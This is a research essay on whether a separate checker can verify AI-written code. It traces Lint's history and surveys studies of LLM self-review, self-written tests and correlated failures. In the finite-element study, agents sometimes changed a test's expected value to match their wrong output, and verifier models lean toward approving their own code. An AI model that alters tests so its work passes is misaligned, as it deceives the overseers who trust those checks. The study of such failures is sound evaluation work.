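# Can a separate static checker verify AI-generated code? Johnson's Lint and the independence of author and checker

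## What Lint took over from the compiler, and what Johnson left to the programmer

Lint is a program that reads C programs and lists the places where something looks wrong. It came out of Bell Laboratories in the 1970s, and programmers now call this kind of inspection "linting". Its author, S. C. Johnson, argued in *Lint, a C Program Checker* (1978) that this checking belonged in a separate program from the compiler. Language models now write code too, and the question is how far a separate checker can verify that code, whether it is a set of fixed rules, a proof checker or a second model.

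A *compiler* translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a machine can execute. It rejects text that breaks the grammar of the language, but it translates a good deal of nonsense without any message. *Dynamic checking* looks for the nonsense by running the program on chosen inputs and observing what happens, while *static checking* looks for it by reading the program. A test covers only the paths that its inputs take, whereas a static checker can consider paths that no test took. The static checker has to do some guessing, because no program can work out in general what another program will do when it runs. A *fixed analyser* is a conventional static checker that applies set rules, as Lint does. The *author model* is the language model that wrote the code under review.

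Each problem that a checker reports, tied to a place in the code, is an *alert*. An alert on code that is in fact right is a *false alarm*. A real fault on which the checker stays silent is a *miss*. *Precision* is the share of alerts that point to real faults, and *recall* is the share of real faults that the checker reports. Suppose a program has ten faults and a checker prints twenty alerts, eight of which point to eight different faults. Precision is then 8/20, or 40%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. The user can work out the precision by going through the twenty alerts. Working out the recall takes a list of all ten faults, which nobody has outside an experiment. (For a checker that accepts or rejects whole programs, precision means the share of accepted programs that are right.)

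Judging whether a program is right requires a *specification*, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, in prose, tests or formal logic. Lint had only the source code, some descriptions of libraries and the rules of C, so it could find code that was inconsistent or broke those rules. A function that computed a tax at the wrong rate would pass if it was consistent and its types were correct.

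### A sort and a small program

Lint began with a bug that C compilers of the early 1970s did not catch. A C program usually consists of several files, but the compiler translated each file separately, and function declarations did not list argument types. In *What sparked lint?* (2017), a message to a Unix history mailing list, Johnson recalled that when a programmer changed a function and overlooked some of the calls to it, the result was usually a crash.

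Johnson was then writing a compiler that people could adapt easily to new machines. He had its front end, the part that reads source text and works out its structure and types, but no good way to test it. He ran the front end over existing C programs, which tested it and also checked the programs. For every function call and definition, the front end printed a line with the function's name, the location and the argument types. Standard Unix tools sorted the lines, and a small program reported any function whose calls and definition disagreed. Johnson also found and fixed a number of bugs in the front end this way.

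Before Johnson wrote Lint, Barbara Ryder, also at Bell Laboratories, had written PFORT, a program that flagged Fortran constructions that would not work on the six major Fortran compilers of the day. Johnson gives PFORT much of the credit for a symbolic algebra system that ran on all six. He thought of the name Lint while cleaning out the lint trap of his family's clothes dryer.

The 1978 version kept this plan and widened it from functions to all external names, meaning the functions and variables that other files can refer to. The first of Lint's two programs is a version of the portable compiler without the part that generates machine code. It writes a text file with a line for each appearance of an external name: the name, the context (use, definition or declaration), the type, the file and the line number. Problems inside a single function need no such comparison, and Lint reports them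 as it goes. Take a made-up case in which one file defines a function `area` with two integer arguments and another file calls it with one. After the sort the two lines stand next to each other:

```
area   definition   int (int, int)   shapes.c   12
area   use          int (int)        main.c     40
```

The second program, which Johnson describes as "rather small", only has to compare adjacent entries. Neither file contains an error by itself, so a compiler that checks them one at a time accepts both. To include libraries in the comparison, Lint reads files of dummy definitions that list the argument and return types.

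### A function that returns a value on only one path

Checks within a function are harder, because the answer depends on the order in which things happen when the program runs. Johnson gives this example:

```
f ( a ) {
    if ( a ) return ( 3 );
    g ( );
}
```

If `a` is non-zero, `f` returns 3. If `a` is zero, `f` calls `g` and ends without returning a defined value, so a caller that uses the result gets whatever was last left in the register for returned values. Lint prints a message about `f`. Testing can easily miss this sort of fault. Johnson had seen a similar one in a program that used the value of a function that returned none. The program worked because the right number happened to be in that register already.

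Now let `g` be a function like `exit`, which ends the whole program. Execution cannot reach the end of `f`, and the code is correct, but Lint prints the same message. Lint cannot detect that a function never returns. Johnson calls this "an important area of blindness", and the *lint(1)* page of the Seventh Edition UNIX Programmer's Manual says "this causes various lies." Lint therefore raises a false alarm here and misses unreachable code after a call to `exit`. Johnson reported that the check had found some potentially serious bugs but also accounted for a substantial fraction of Lint's noise.

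Johnson knowingly took other shortcuts. To find variables that a function reads before giving them a value, Lint compares positions in the file and prints an alert if the first use appears before the first assignment. This check is fast because it doesn't trace the order of execution, and Johnson accepted that it would flag a few legal programs with many `goto` jumps. The rule must also miss some faults. If the only assignment is inside an `if` whose condition turns out false, and the use comes later in the file, Lint prints nothing because the assignment still appears first.

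### Why two programs

In the paper's conclusion, Johnson argues for keeping Lint separate from the compiler. The compiler turns program text into something that runs, quickly and accurately, and it can be fast because Lint does the slower checking. Lint checks "portability, style, and efficiency", and it "can afford to be wrong" because its errors are "merely annoying, not fatal". The programmer can work at one stage "solely on the algorithms, data structures, and correctness of the program" and add portability later with Lint's help.

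*Portability of C Programs and the UNIX System* (Johnson and Ritchie, 1978) gives a fuller account of why the checks went into a separate program. Dennis Ritchie had designed C, and he and Johnson were moving the Unix operating system from the PDP-11 to a different kind of computer, the Interdata 8/32. Many, perhaps most, Unix programs broke the strict type rules, but these tens of thousands of lines of code all worked on the PDP-11. A compiler that enforced the rules would have rejected working software, whereas a separate program could report the violations and leave the code running. Johnson and Ritchie also note that the compilers were already large, and that much of the checking did not apply to the particular machine they ran on. Lint could compare files with one another, which the compilers could not. A bug in Lint also could not damage compiled code, since the programmer could ignore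 the spurious messages.

The arrangement worked for its intended purpose. The main part of the operating system's kernel was about 7,000 lines of C, of which only about 350 differed between the two machines. Most of the work of preparing that code was declaring everything properly to satisfy Lint and replacing fixed numbers with named parameters.

Johnson separates the checker from the compiler in this argument, which hardly concerns the author of the code. He could assume that a person wrote the program and that a tool which worked quite differently checked it. That assumption is in doubt when one language model writes the code and another checks it. Neither 1978 paper defends it, because nobody then had a reason to.

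Lint's licence to be wrong also depends on nobody treating an empty report as approval. Under that condition, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a miss leaves the program no worse than it was before Lint ran. Once a team ships code because the checker printed nothing, a miss is as harmful as the fault it let through, and the original excuse for a loose checker no longer applies.

Johnson leaves correctness to the programmer and does not claim that Lint verifies it. In the abstract he says that Lint finds "a number of bugs and obscurities", but finding some bugs does not establish that none remain. The closest either paper comes to a guarantee is Johnson and Ritchie's description of programs acceptable to Lint as "guaranteed to be free from most common type errors". That covers one class of error and, depending on how one reads "most", perhaps not all of that class. The manual's title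 line reads "a C program verifier", but according to the description below it, Lint only "attempts to detect" features that are likely to be bugs, non-portable, or wasteful.

The popular view of Lint as a second pass that catches what a busy author overlooks extends Johnson's claim. Worley (1990), in *lint, was Re*, quotes the programmer Bart Massey, who turned Lint on only after staring at broken code for hours and often found that it flagged a legal but questionable line that made the whole problem clear. Jones, in *Lint*, a column for beginners, recommends the tool as the closest thing to an infinitely patient expert who inspects every inch of the code. Both are believable accounts of a useful program, but Massey already knew his code was broken, so his experience doesn't show how often broken code goes through Lint without a message.

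### The limits Johnson admitted

Johnson wrote that messages of the form "xxx might be a bug" are easy to generate, but acceptable only in proportion to the fraction of them that uncover real bugs. If that fraction, now called precision, falls too low, the messages lose credibility and obscure the important ones. He did not specify a threshold.

In an early encounter with machine-written code, Johnson turned off one of Lint's messages by default. Yacc and lex, two tools that write C programs from a short description, could leave hundreds of unreachable `break` statements in their output. Alerts about these would all have been true, so they would not have lowered Lint's precision in the strict sense, but they would have tried the user's patience. The statements did little harm and there was typically nothing the user could do about them, so Lint reported them only on request.

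Johnson had less to offer about missed errors. He explained that Lint was difficult to write partly because users usually don't notice when it misses an error, but report a false alarm immediately. A maintainer who works from complaints therefore hears about false alarms but not misses. A checker maintained this way would probably issue fewer warnings over the years, and the complaints would not show whether it had also become worse at finding errors.

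Johnson provided directives, special words inside comments, for occasions when "the programmer is smarter than lint". The comment `/* NOTREACHED */` after the call to `g` in the example above removes the false alarm. Other directives turn off strict type checking for the next expression or stop messages about unused arguments. Compilers skip comments, so the directives don't change the compiled program. An explicit type conversion has a similar effect on Lint's messages. Lint reports `p = 1` where `p` is a pointer to characters, but by default it accepts `p = (char *)1` because the programmer "has clearly signaled his intentions". Directives and conversions let the author overrule the checker, which is sensible when the author knows something the checker cannot work out, but Lint cannot distinguish an informed `NOTREACHED` from one added just to silence a message.

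Lint was never fully independent of the compiler. The two shared a preprocessor, the program that expands abbreviations and pulls in other files before compilation. Lint also reused the machine-independent code from the portable compiler's first pass, about 4,000 lines by Johnson and Ritchie's figures for the Interdata version. If that code misread a C construct, the compiler and Lint would make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. Johnson and Ritchie count the sharing as an advantage because it made Lint easy to produce. The shared front end also meant that both programs interpreted C the same way, a benefit users came to appreciate only after losing it.

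### The quarrel over a separate program

That agreement did not last. According to Ritchie (1993), in *The Development of the C Language*, nearly every C compiler at the start of the 1980s descended from Johnson's, but by 1985 many were independent of it. Users began to argue on the network's discussion groups about whether a separate Lint made sense.

In May 1986 someone complained that C was the only language he could remember that needed a second program to find errors. Gwyn (1986), in *questions from using lint*, replied that PL/I and Fortran had also had separate checking compilers, and that he often recompiled software he had already run through Lint, so checking it again would be a waste. He added that on a small machine such as the PDP-11, two programs could compile and check code better than one program could without a complicated design. Lint was also portable. He ran the same version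 on three architectures, while a compiler that generates code depends on the machine.

Three days later Meyer (1986), in *Problems with lint as a seperate program*, raised a problem that none of these points addresses. At least once, Lint had not accepted quite the same language as `cc`, the C compiler. Unless Lint is just "cc with a magic flag", somebody has to update it whenever the compiler changes. Gwyn's portable Lint if anything makes this worse, since one checker on three architectures may have to match three compilers. Meyer had been using a compiler with many of the checks built in and was delighted with it. It caught most of the coding errors that Lint did, and because it issued warnings instead of refusing to compile, programmers could still use a suspicious construction in the rare cases where it was correct. He granted that it didn't help with moving code to other machines.

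The best case for keeping Lint separate came from Quiroz (1989), in *So where is a lint for ANSI C code?*, replying to a suggestion that the warnings in GCC, the free GNU compiler, were good enough. Quiroz had once helped some people whose program declared the same structure (a record with named fields) in two files, with two of the fields in a different order. Each file compiled without a message, and the debugger "just went crazy". Running Lint over the whole program revealed the two definitions. Quiroz told the story from memory and could not reproduce the fault on a later system. Johnson's 1978 version would not have found it, since it did not try to match structure declarations across files, so somebody must have improved Lint in the meantime. The argument holds even without the anecdote, because a tool that reads one file at a time cannot detect a disagreement between two.

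The language and its compilers took over most of Lint's checks. The ANSI standard of 1989 put the types of a function's arguments into its declaration, which Ritchie considers the one important change the committee made to the language itself. A compiler could then check a call against the declaration without opening the file that defines the function. Ritchie had left these types out of the original C partly to avoid checking across files, which Lint then did. GCC's `-Wall` option, which turns on a group of warnings, covers many of the remaining checks.

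| What Lint reported in 1978 | Example | Later home |
|---|---|---|
| A call that disagrees with the definition | one argument where the function takes two | ANSI C declarations |
| A value returned on only some paths | the function `f` above | `-Wreturn-type` |
| A variable read before it has a value | a sum that starts from nothing | `-Wuninitialized` |
| A variable changed and used in one expression | `a[i] = b[i++]` | `-Wsequence-point` |
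| Misleading operator precedence | `x&077 == 0` | `-Wparentheses` |
| An operation with no effect | the `*` in `*p++;` | `-Wunused-value` |

The check still produced false alarms after compilers adopted it. In *false alarm on noreturn via static function*, Eggert (2021) sent the GCC developers an example from Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands, in which `-Wreturn-type` wrongly warned that control could reach the end of a function. Johnson had described the same kind of mistake 43 years earlier. His remedy also has successors, such as Microsoft's *noreturn* attribute. A programmer adds it to a function's declaration to state that the function never returns, and the warning goes away.

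Johnson does not seem to have held to separation as a principle. The later Lint-like program he is proudest of sits inside the editor of MATLAB, a language for numerical work, and flags faulty code almost as soon as the user types it.

Lint in FreeBSD, a free operating system in the Unix family, shows what can happen to a separate checker that nobody maintains. By 2013, one developer had remarked that nobody wanted to update it to recent C standards, in an exchange preserved in *svn commit* (Kaduk, 2013). In *Goodbye for lint(1)*, Belousov (2016) found that the tool ran the preprocessor with an option that removed the symbols identifying the processor. On amd64, the usual 64-bit PC architecture, it therefore could not have worked correctly at any time in the life of FreeBSD 10, yet nobody had complained in about three years. Belousov favoured the explanation that hardly anyone was running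 it, though the lack of complaints also fits Johnson's remark about unnoticed misses. He deleted the tool in November 2017, calling it a fossil in the commit message.

Other maintainers have dealt with drift by keeping Lint up to date. Oracle supplies a Lint that issues every error and warning of its C compiler and adds its own. NetBSD, another free Unix, still has a separate Lint, and the manual page by Pohl and Illig (2025), *lint(1)*, documents a mode for C23, a recent version of the C standard. This Lint still runs in two passes, and its manual page still has the title "a C program verifier".

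Meyer's magic flag also exists in GCC, where `-fanalyzer` turns on a built-in static analyser that follows paths through a program from one function into the next. Although the analyser is part of the compiler, it has not always kept up with it. David Malcolm of Red Hat (2026), who develops it, explains that before GCC 16 it ignored the way GCC represents exceptions (C++'s mechanism for abandoning a computation when something goes wrong), so it followed paths that could not occur and printed irrelevant results. The new version handles exceptions, but on complex code it may reach its analysis limit after covering only a small fraction of the program. Malcolm reports that it now misses problems where it used to raise false alarms, and he still does not recommend it for C++.

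## Why a language model misses faults in its own code

The easiest way to check a program is to ask its author to look again. In a *self-check*, the model that wrote the code judges it, either in the same session or in a new one. If self-checks caught most faults, a separate checker would add little, and its similarity to the author would hardly matter.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) summarises the early debate over whether a model can correct its own output. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, reported improvements. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found that unaided self-correction often failed to help and could make answers worse. All of this early work used models that newer ones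 have long surpassed, so it is useful only as history.

### Lapses and misconceptions

A model can miss a fault in its own code for two reasons, which call for different remedies. This section sorts the results of the studies below by reason. Its names for the two reasons are not standard terms, and none of the studies uses them.

In a made-up task, orders over 100 euros get a 10% discount. A *lapse* is an error that the author model would usually not make again, such as writing `total * 0.1` instead of `total * 0.9`, so that an order of 200 euros costs 20 euros instead of 180. A *misconception* is an error that the model repeats on every attempt because it has misread the task or is wrong about how a library behaves. For example, it applies the discount only to the part above 100 euros, so the same order costs 190 euros.

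If most missed faults are lapses, a second look should catch many of them, and the author model should review its own code about as well as it reviews anyone else's. If most are misconceptions, we would expect the author model to approve its own wrong code and write tests that agree with it, however often someone asks it to check. Only outside information would then help, such as a failing test or a reviewer that interprets the task differently.

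The code alone doesn't always show whether an error is a slip or a misconception. Tang asked Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, for a program that communicates over raw network sockets and does not use Python's `urllib` library. All nine versions used sockets as instructed but also called `urllib.parse` to split the web address into its parts. The model may have interpreted the ban correctly but used `urllib.parse` out of habit, or it may have interpreted the ban as covering only the networking functions. Since the error appeared in every version, in practice it behaves like a misconception. A fixed rule that searches for the word `urllib` finds it.

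### What a second look is worth

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a model gains from checking itself. They used 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A solver model answered each problem, and a verifier model read the problem and the answer, reasoned step by step and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier was either the solver itself, another model from the same family or a model from a different family. The researchers told every verifier that it was a teacher marking a student's answer, so a model checking itself was not told that the answer was its own.

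Their measure, *verifier gain*, assumes a simple way of using the verdicts: the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. In the long run, the share of accepted answers that are right equals the verifier's precision. The gain is that precision minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. Let `a` be the solver's accuracy, `t` the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and `f` the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

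```
precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)
gain      = precision − a
```

Three made-up cases with 100 answers each show how this differs from counting correct verdicts.

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver right 60% of the time, strict verifier | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 82% | 54/66 = 82% | 22 points |
| Same solver, lenient verifier | 54 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 60% | 54/88 = 61% | 1 point |
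| Solver right 90% of the time, verifier accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90/100 = 90% | 0 points |

The last verifier has the highest share of correct verdicts but is useless, because the gain is zero whenever `t` equals `f`. The verifier then rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. Lu and colleagues tested the formula against real improvements by running the procedure with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. Its predictions came closer to the measured improvement as the number of attempts grew.

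Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in another family. More accurate models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. The similarity between solver and verifier seems to matter in itself, since verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers resembled their own.

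The strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Part of the reason must be that they had little room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time cannot gain more than 10 points from any verifier, and when a model checks itself, a better verifier always comes with a better solver. That doesn't explain why more of the wrong answers passed the check. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work has presumably caught most of its lapses, so the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones that its own checking misses. The evidence is indirect, since a model can write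 "wait" without checking anything, and it covers only four model families.

None of the nine benchmarks contains code. They cover logic and calculation (Sudoku, a satisfiability puzzle called 3SAT, and matrix multiplication), school and competition mathematics, and knowledge, from common sense to graduate-level science. Verification helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku with a few simple rules, whereas checking a factual answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one. Checking code takes both rules and knowledge, because a reviewer can trace a loop line by line but has to know what a library function does. The results therefore give reason to expect that models check their own code poorly, but confirming this would require tests on code.

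### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, usually check their work by writing tests, which is a form of dynamic checking. The model has to supply the expected answers, so its tests can repeat its mistakes, although testing seems more objective than rereading because the computer decides whether a test passes. In the discount example, a model with the misconception writes a test in which an order of 200 euros should cost 190, so the wrong code passes and correct code would fail.

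Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, had three models write 50 tests each for competitive-programming problems, then ran the tests on wrong programs that people had submitted. Many of the tests were invalid, and the valid ones often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong programs. They caught every known wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems. But the models' own solutions passed these tests easily. When Ma and colleagues plotted the errors in the programs, the models' errors clustered tightly, while people's were widely scattered. A model that overlooks an edge case while coding is likely to overlook it again while testing.

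They also found that test suites built from model output missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. That comparison includes only known bugs, so the suites may still miss many bugs in AI-generated code. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tests come partly from models, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

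Writing more tests of the same kind helps less than one might hope. Suppose each test has a probability `p` of exposing a fault, and `r` is the average correlation between the tests' results. Ma and colleagues derive an approximate ceiling on the probability that a suite of any size exposes the fault:

```
ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)
```

If `p` and `r` are both 0.1, no number of tests does better than about ten independent ones, so the chance of finding the fault is at most 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A hundred independent tests would almost certainly find it. In their experiments with random inputs, detection did level off below 100%.

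*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by some of the same researchers, compared two ways of testing models' programs. In one, the model wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs. In the other, the model only generated random inputs, and a correct solution supplied the outputs. The programs scored up to 40% higher than on the official tests in the first condition, but only up to 5% higher in the second. Much of the inflation therefore seems to come from the model's expected outputs, although the two conditions also used different inputs. The programs still failed some tests in both conditions, so self-written tests are not worthless.

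The order in which a model writes code and tests also matters. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests a model generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests generated independently of the code. The faults had carried over into the tests, so the tests agreed with the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example. The correct function compares two pieces of text character by character, while the buggy one calls `equals`, which can return false for two objects of different types that hold the same characters. The model wrote a test that expects "true" when it was shown the correct function, and one that expects "false" when it was shown the buggy one.

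### 249 wrong programs that agents had finished

The most detailed account of how self-checks go wrong comes from engineering software. The finite element method calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. For *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 finite element programming tasks and let them run and revise their code before submitting it. The oracle, which is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, was a comparison with reference outputs on fixed inputs. The models submitted 249 finished programs that failed it. Hamdi and colleagues then reviewed the recorded sessions to see why the models' own checks had not prevented these failures. The checks in one session could have several weaknesses.

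| Weakness in the agent's checks | Sessions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left out | 182 (73.1%) | Tests on a perfect cube only; the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties tested | 175 (70.3%) | A symmetric matrix counted as proof of the whole formula |
| An unvalidated assumption or error shared with the code | 71 (28.5%) | The same misreading of a material parameter in program and tests |
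| Test or interpretation changed to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | A correct expected stress replaced by one that matched the wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | A late edit that produced negative values for a quantity that only accumulates |
| Test too loose to fail | 11 (4.4%) | A tolerance larger than the displacement it was meant to check |

The 71 sessions with a shared assumption or error are the clearest cases of misconception. In one, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misinterpreted a parameter for how a metal hardens. It used the same misinterpretation to calculate the results its tests expected, so the program passed them, but it then failed four of the five benchmark checks. The 15 untested late edits look like lapses, and a simple rule that only tested code can be submitted could prevent them. The two largest groups could be misconceptions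 or lapses. An agent that never tests a distorted shape may not have seen that it was relevant to the task, or may have stopped too early.

The 28.5% is a share of failed programs, so it doesn't measure how often agents in general write tests that share their errors. It also depends on the judgement of other models. Three models labelled every session and agreed completely on 104, and a fourth decided the remaining 145.

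Being good at writing code did not make a model good at testing it. When the models wrote programs and tests as separate tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. The average for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 82.6%.

Hamdi and colleagues also had Astra write the programs and Fable test them from the task description, without seeing the source code or Astra's conversation. Only six of the 85 submissions were wrong. The result fits the idea that the tester should not inherit the author's reading of the task, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. It also added a second model, hid the source code and used more computation, and it had no comparison run in which Astra or Fable tested and revised its own code.

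### Evidence that self-checks help

*Coding Triangle* also has a result that supports self-checks. DeepSeek-V3 judged solutions to 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Its judgements of human solutions became less accurate as the problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own solutions rose again on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise its mistakes on those problems.

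The base rate weakens this conclusion. The model gets most of the hardest problems wrong, and if 95 of 100 solutions are wrong, a judge that rejects all of them is right 95% of the time without finding any errors. Zhang and colleagues note that correct rejections made up most of DeepSeek-V3's accurate judgements of weaker models' solutions to such problems, and that DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to call its own solutions correct. The result does show that the model is not equally confident about everything it writes, which could help in deciding what to send to an outside checker.

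In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex GPT-5.5 also raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts.

On larger projects, self-review brings losses as well as gains. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original tasks behind 212 real changes to open-source projects that had passed review and later turned out to contain a defect. It counted how often the new code did what the task asked and also avoided the defect. The task descriptions did not mention the defects, so an agent had to think of them itself. Self-review raised the number of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 did both from 52 to 76. But the number on which it did what was asked, with or without the defect, fell from 165 to 145, because the review also broke working code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first number rose from 39 to 51 and the second fell from 179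 to 148.

Asking the agents at the start to think about edge cases helped about as much and did less damage, at least for these two models. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed the task and avoided the defect on 67 of the 212 tasks, and still did what was asked on 175. Many of these oversights therefore behave like lapses that a general reminder can prevent, but others do not. In one task, all eleven models changed some code so that it read a Python generator twice. A generator can be read only once, so the second reading returns nothing. A human later fixed this with one line.

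When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models, they fixed it 91% of the time on average, but the same models avoided it on only 20% of tasks when nobody mentioned it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found that models rejected valid corrections to their own texts about as often as models that had not written those texts. That experiment did not involve code, and it was too small to rule out differences below about 13 percentage points. Together, the two studies suggest that the difficulty lies in noticing the fault.

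### How late-2026 models judge their own code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested self-review with ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They took 109 wrong programs from each model and paired each with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. Every model then reviewed programs by all ten models. The reviewers were not told which model had written each program. They could write and run their own tests, and nearly always did. Restricting the results to reviews with working tests changed no figure by more than two points.

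The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37–52% of those by other authors. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The gap was about five points for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, and too small to distinguish from zero for the remaining four models.

The results on correct programs complicate the case that a model misses faults in its own code because it still holds the misconceptions that caused them. The GPT models rejected 45–61% of correct programs by others and only 14–34% of their own. They were more lenient with their own code by roughly 30 points whether it was right or wrong, but a misconception should produce extra leniency only towards wrong code. Their behaviour is closer to a general preference for programs written the way they would write them, and their approval is almost no evidence that a program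 works. Opus 5.5 is a better candidate for shared errors. It rejected only about 8% of correct programs overall, so general leniency probably cannot explain its 15-point gap on the wrong ones.

Other research finds both effects. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's by about 12 points more than a neutral judge did, and the preference vanished once the researchers removed surface features of style from the code. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answering questions about medical images favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, as one would expect if misconceptions were the cause. Cuadron and Gupta did not strip the style from their programs, so their figures cannot separate the effect of style from that of misconceptions.

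A different part of their work does roughly separate lapses from misconceptions. Agents worked through chains of 20 requests on the same project, each in a new conversation, while hidden tests recorded what they got wrong. When an agent had broken something and nobody told it, it repaired 8–30% of the newly failing tests during the next request. When one message told it only that verification had failed, it repaired 28–60%. Starting again without the message did not help. This means the agent could find some of the faults but had had no reason to look for them.

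Repeating the message that something was wrong had less and less effect. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message and 54–59% after eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. More than 40% of the failures remained. Some of these requests may have been too hard for the model, but the other failures are what we would expect if the model had a misconception. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling it that something was wrong.

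## How to measure whether author and checker fail together

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, an agent left more than 40% of the failures unrepaired even after eight rounds of being told that something was wrong. A different checker might find faults that the agent cannot, but only if it doesn't miss the same ones. Two checkers that each find 60% of the faults could together find anywhere from 60% to 100% of them.

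### 16 faults or 28

Suppose one checker misses a fault with probability `m1` and another with probability `m2`. The misses are *independent* if a miss by the first checker leaves the second checker's chance of a miss unchanged, and both then miss with probability `m1·m2`. Otherwise the formula needs a second term, the *covariance*. It is positive if the two tend to miss the same faults and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Its size depends on the miss rates and on `r`, the correlation between the misses:

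```
P(both miss) = m1·m2 + covariance
covariance   = r · √( m1(1 − m1) · m2(1 − m2) )
```

If two checkers each miss 40 of 100 faults and their misses are independent, we would expect both to miss the same 16 faults (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12, which raises the number both miss to 28.

| Correlation between the misses | Faults that escape both | Faults that only the second checker finds |
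|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 36 |
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of extra faults the second checker catches. Of the 40 faults that got past the first checker, the second misses 28, or 70%, although it misses only 40% of all faults. A weaker checker can therefore be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with the first's. About 25 of the 100 faults escape both checkers if the second misses 30% of faults with a correlation of 0.6 to the first, but only 20 escape if it misses 50% independently.

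The overlap is hard to judge from the reports alone, because nobody has the full list of 100 faults. With a correlation of 0.5, each checker finds 60 faults and 48 of these are the same, so the team knows of 72. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. The team would think that three faults remained when there were 28, because the method assumes that the checkers miss faults independently.

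The same formula works for an author and a checker. If `m1` is the share of tasks on which the author writes faulty code and `m2` is the share on which the checker would miss the fault, the formula gives the share on which faulty code gets through. *Correlated failure* means that two authors or checkers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### Why separate authors still fail together

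Most of the theory comes from *N-version programming*, a technique from the 1970s for software that must not fail. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the majority decides the output. If three versions each failed independently once in a thousand runs, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million.

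Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams really do work separately. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification and treat the development of one version as a random draw from them. The *difficulty* `d` of an input is the share of these programs that fail on it. On any single input, two separately drawn programs both fail with probability `d²`. But inputs vary, so the probability for an unknown input is the average of `d²`:

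```
P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d
```

The first term is what we would get if the versions failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from some that practically never occur. In any realistic case, then, two versions fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even though neither team copied anything. If one version has failed, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

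The effect can be very large. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs. One arrives 99% of the time, and no version fails on it. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of versions fail on each. An average version fails with probability 0.0058, so if versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.000034. The correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

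Lapses and misconceptions, the two kinds of error from the previous section, are the extreme cases of this formula. Suppose a model makes only lapses, which occur at random on 10% of its attempts at any task. Difficulty is then 0.1 for every task, its variance is zero, and two attempts both fail 1% of the time. If the model instead has a misconception about 10% of the tasks and always gets the others right, difficulty is 1 for those tasks and 0 for the rest. The average is still 0.1, but two attempts fail together 10% of the time, so the second attempt doesn't help.

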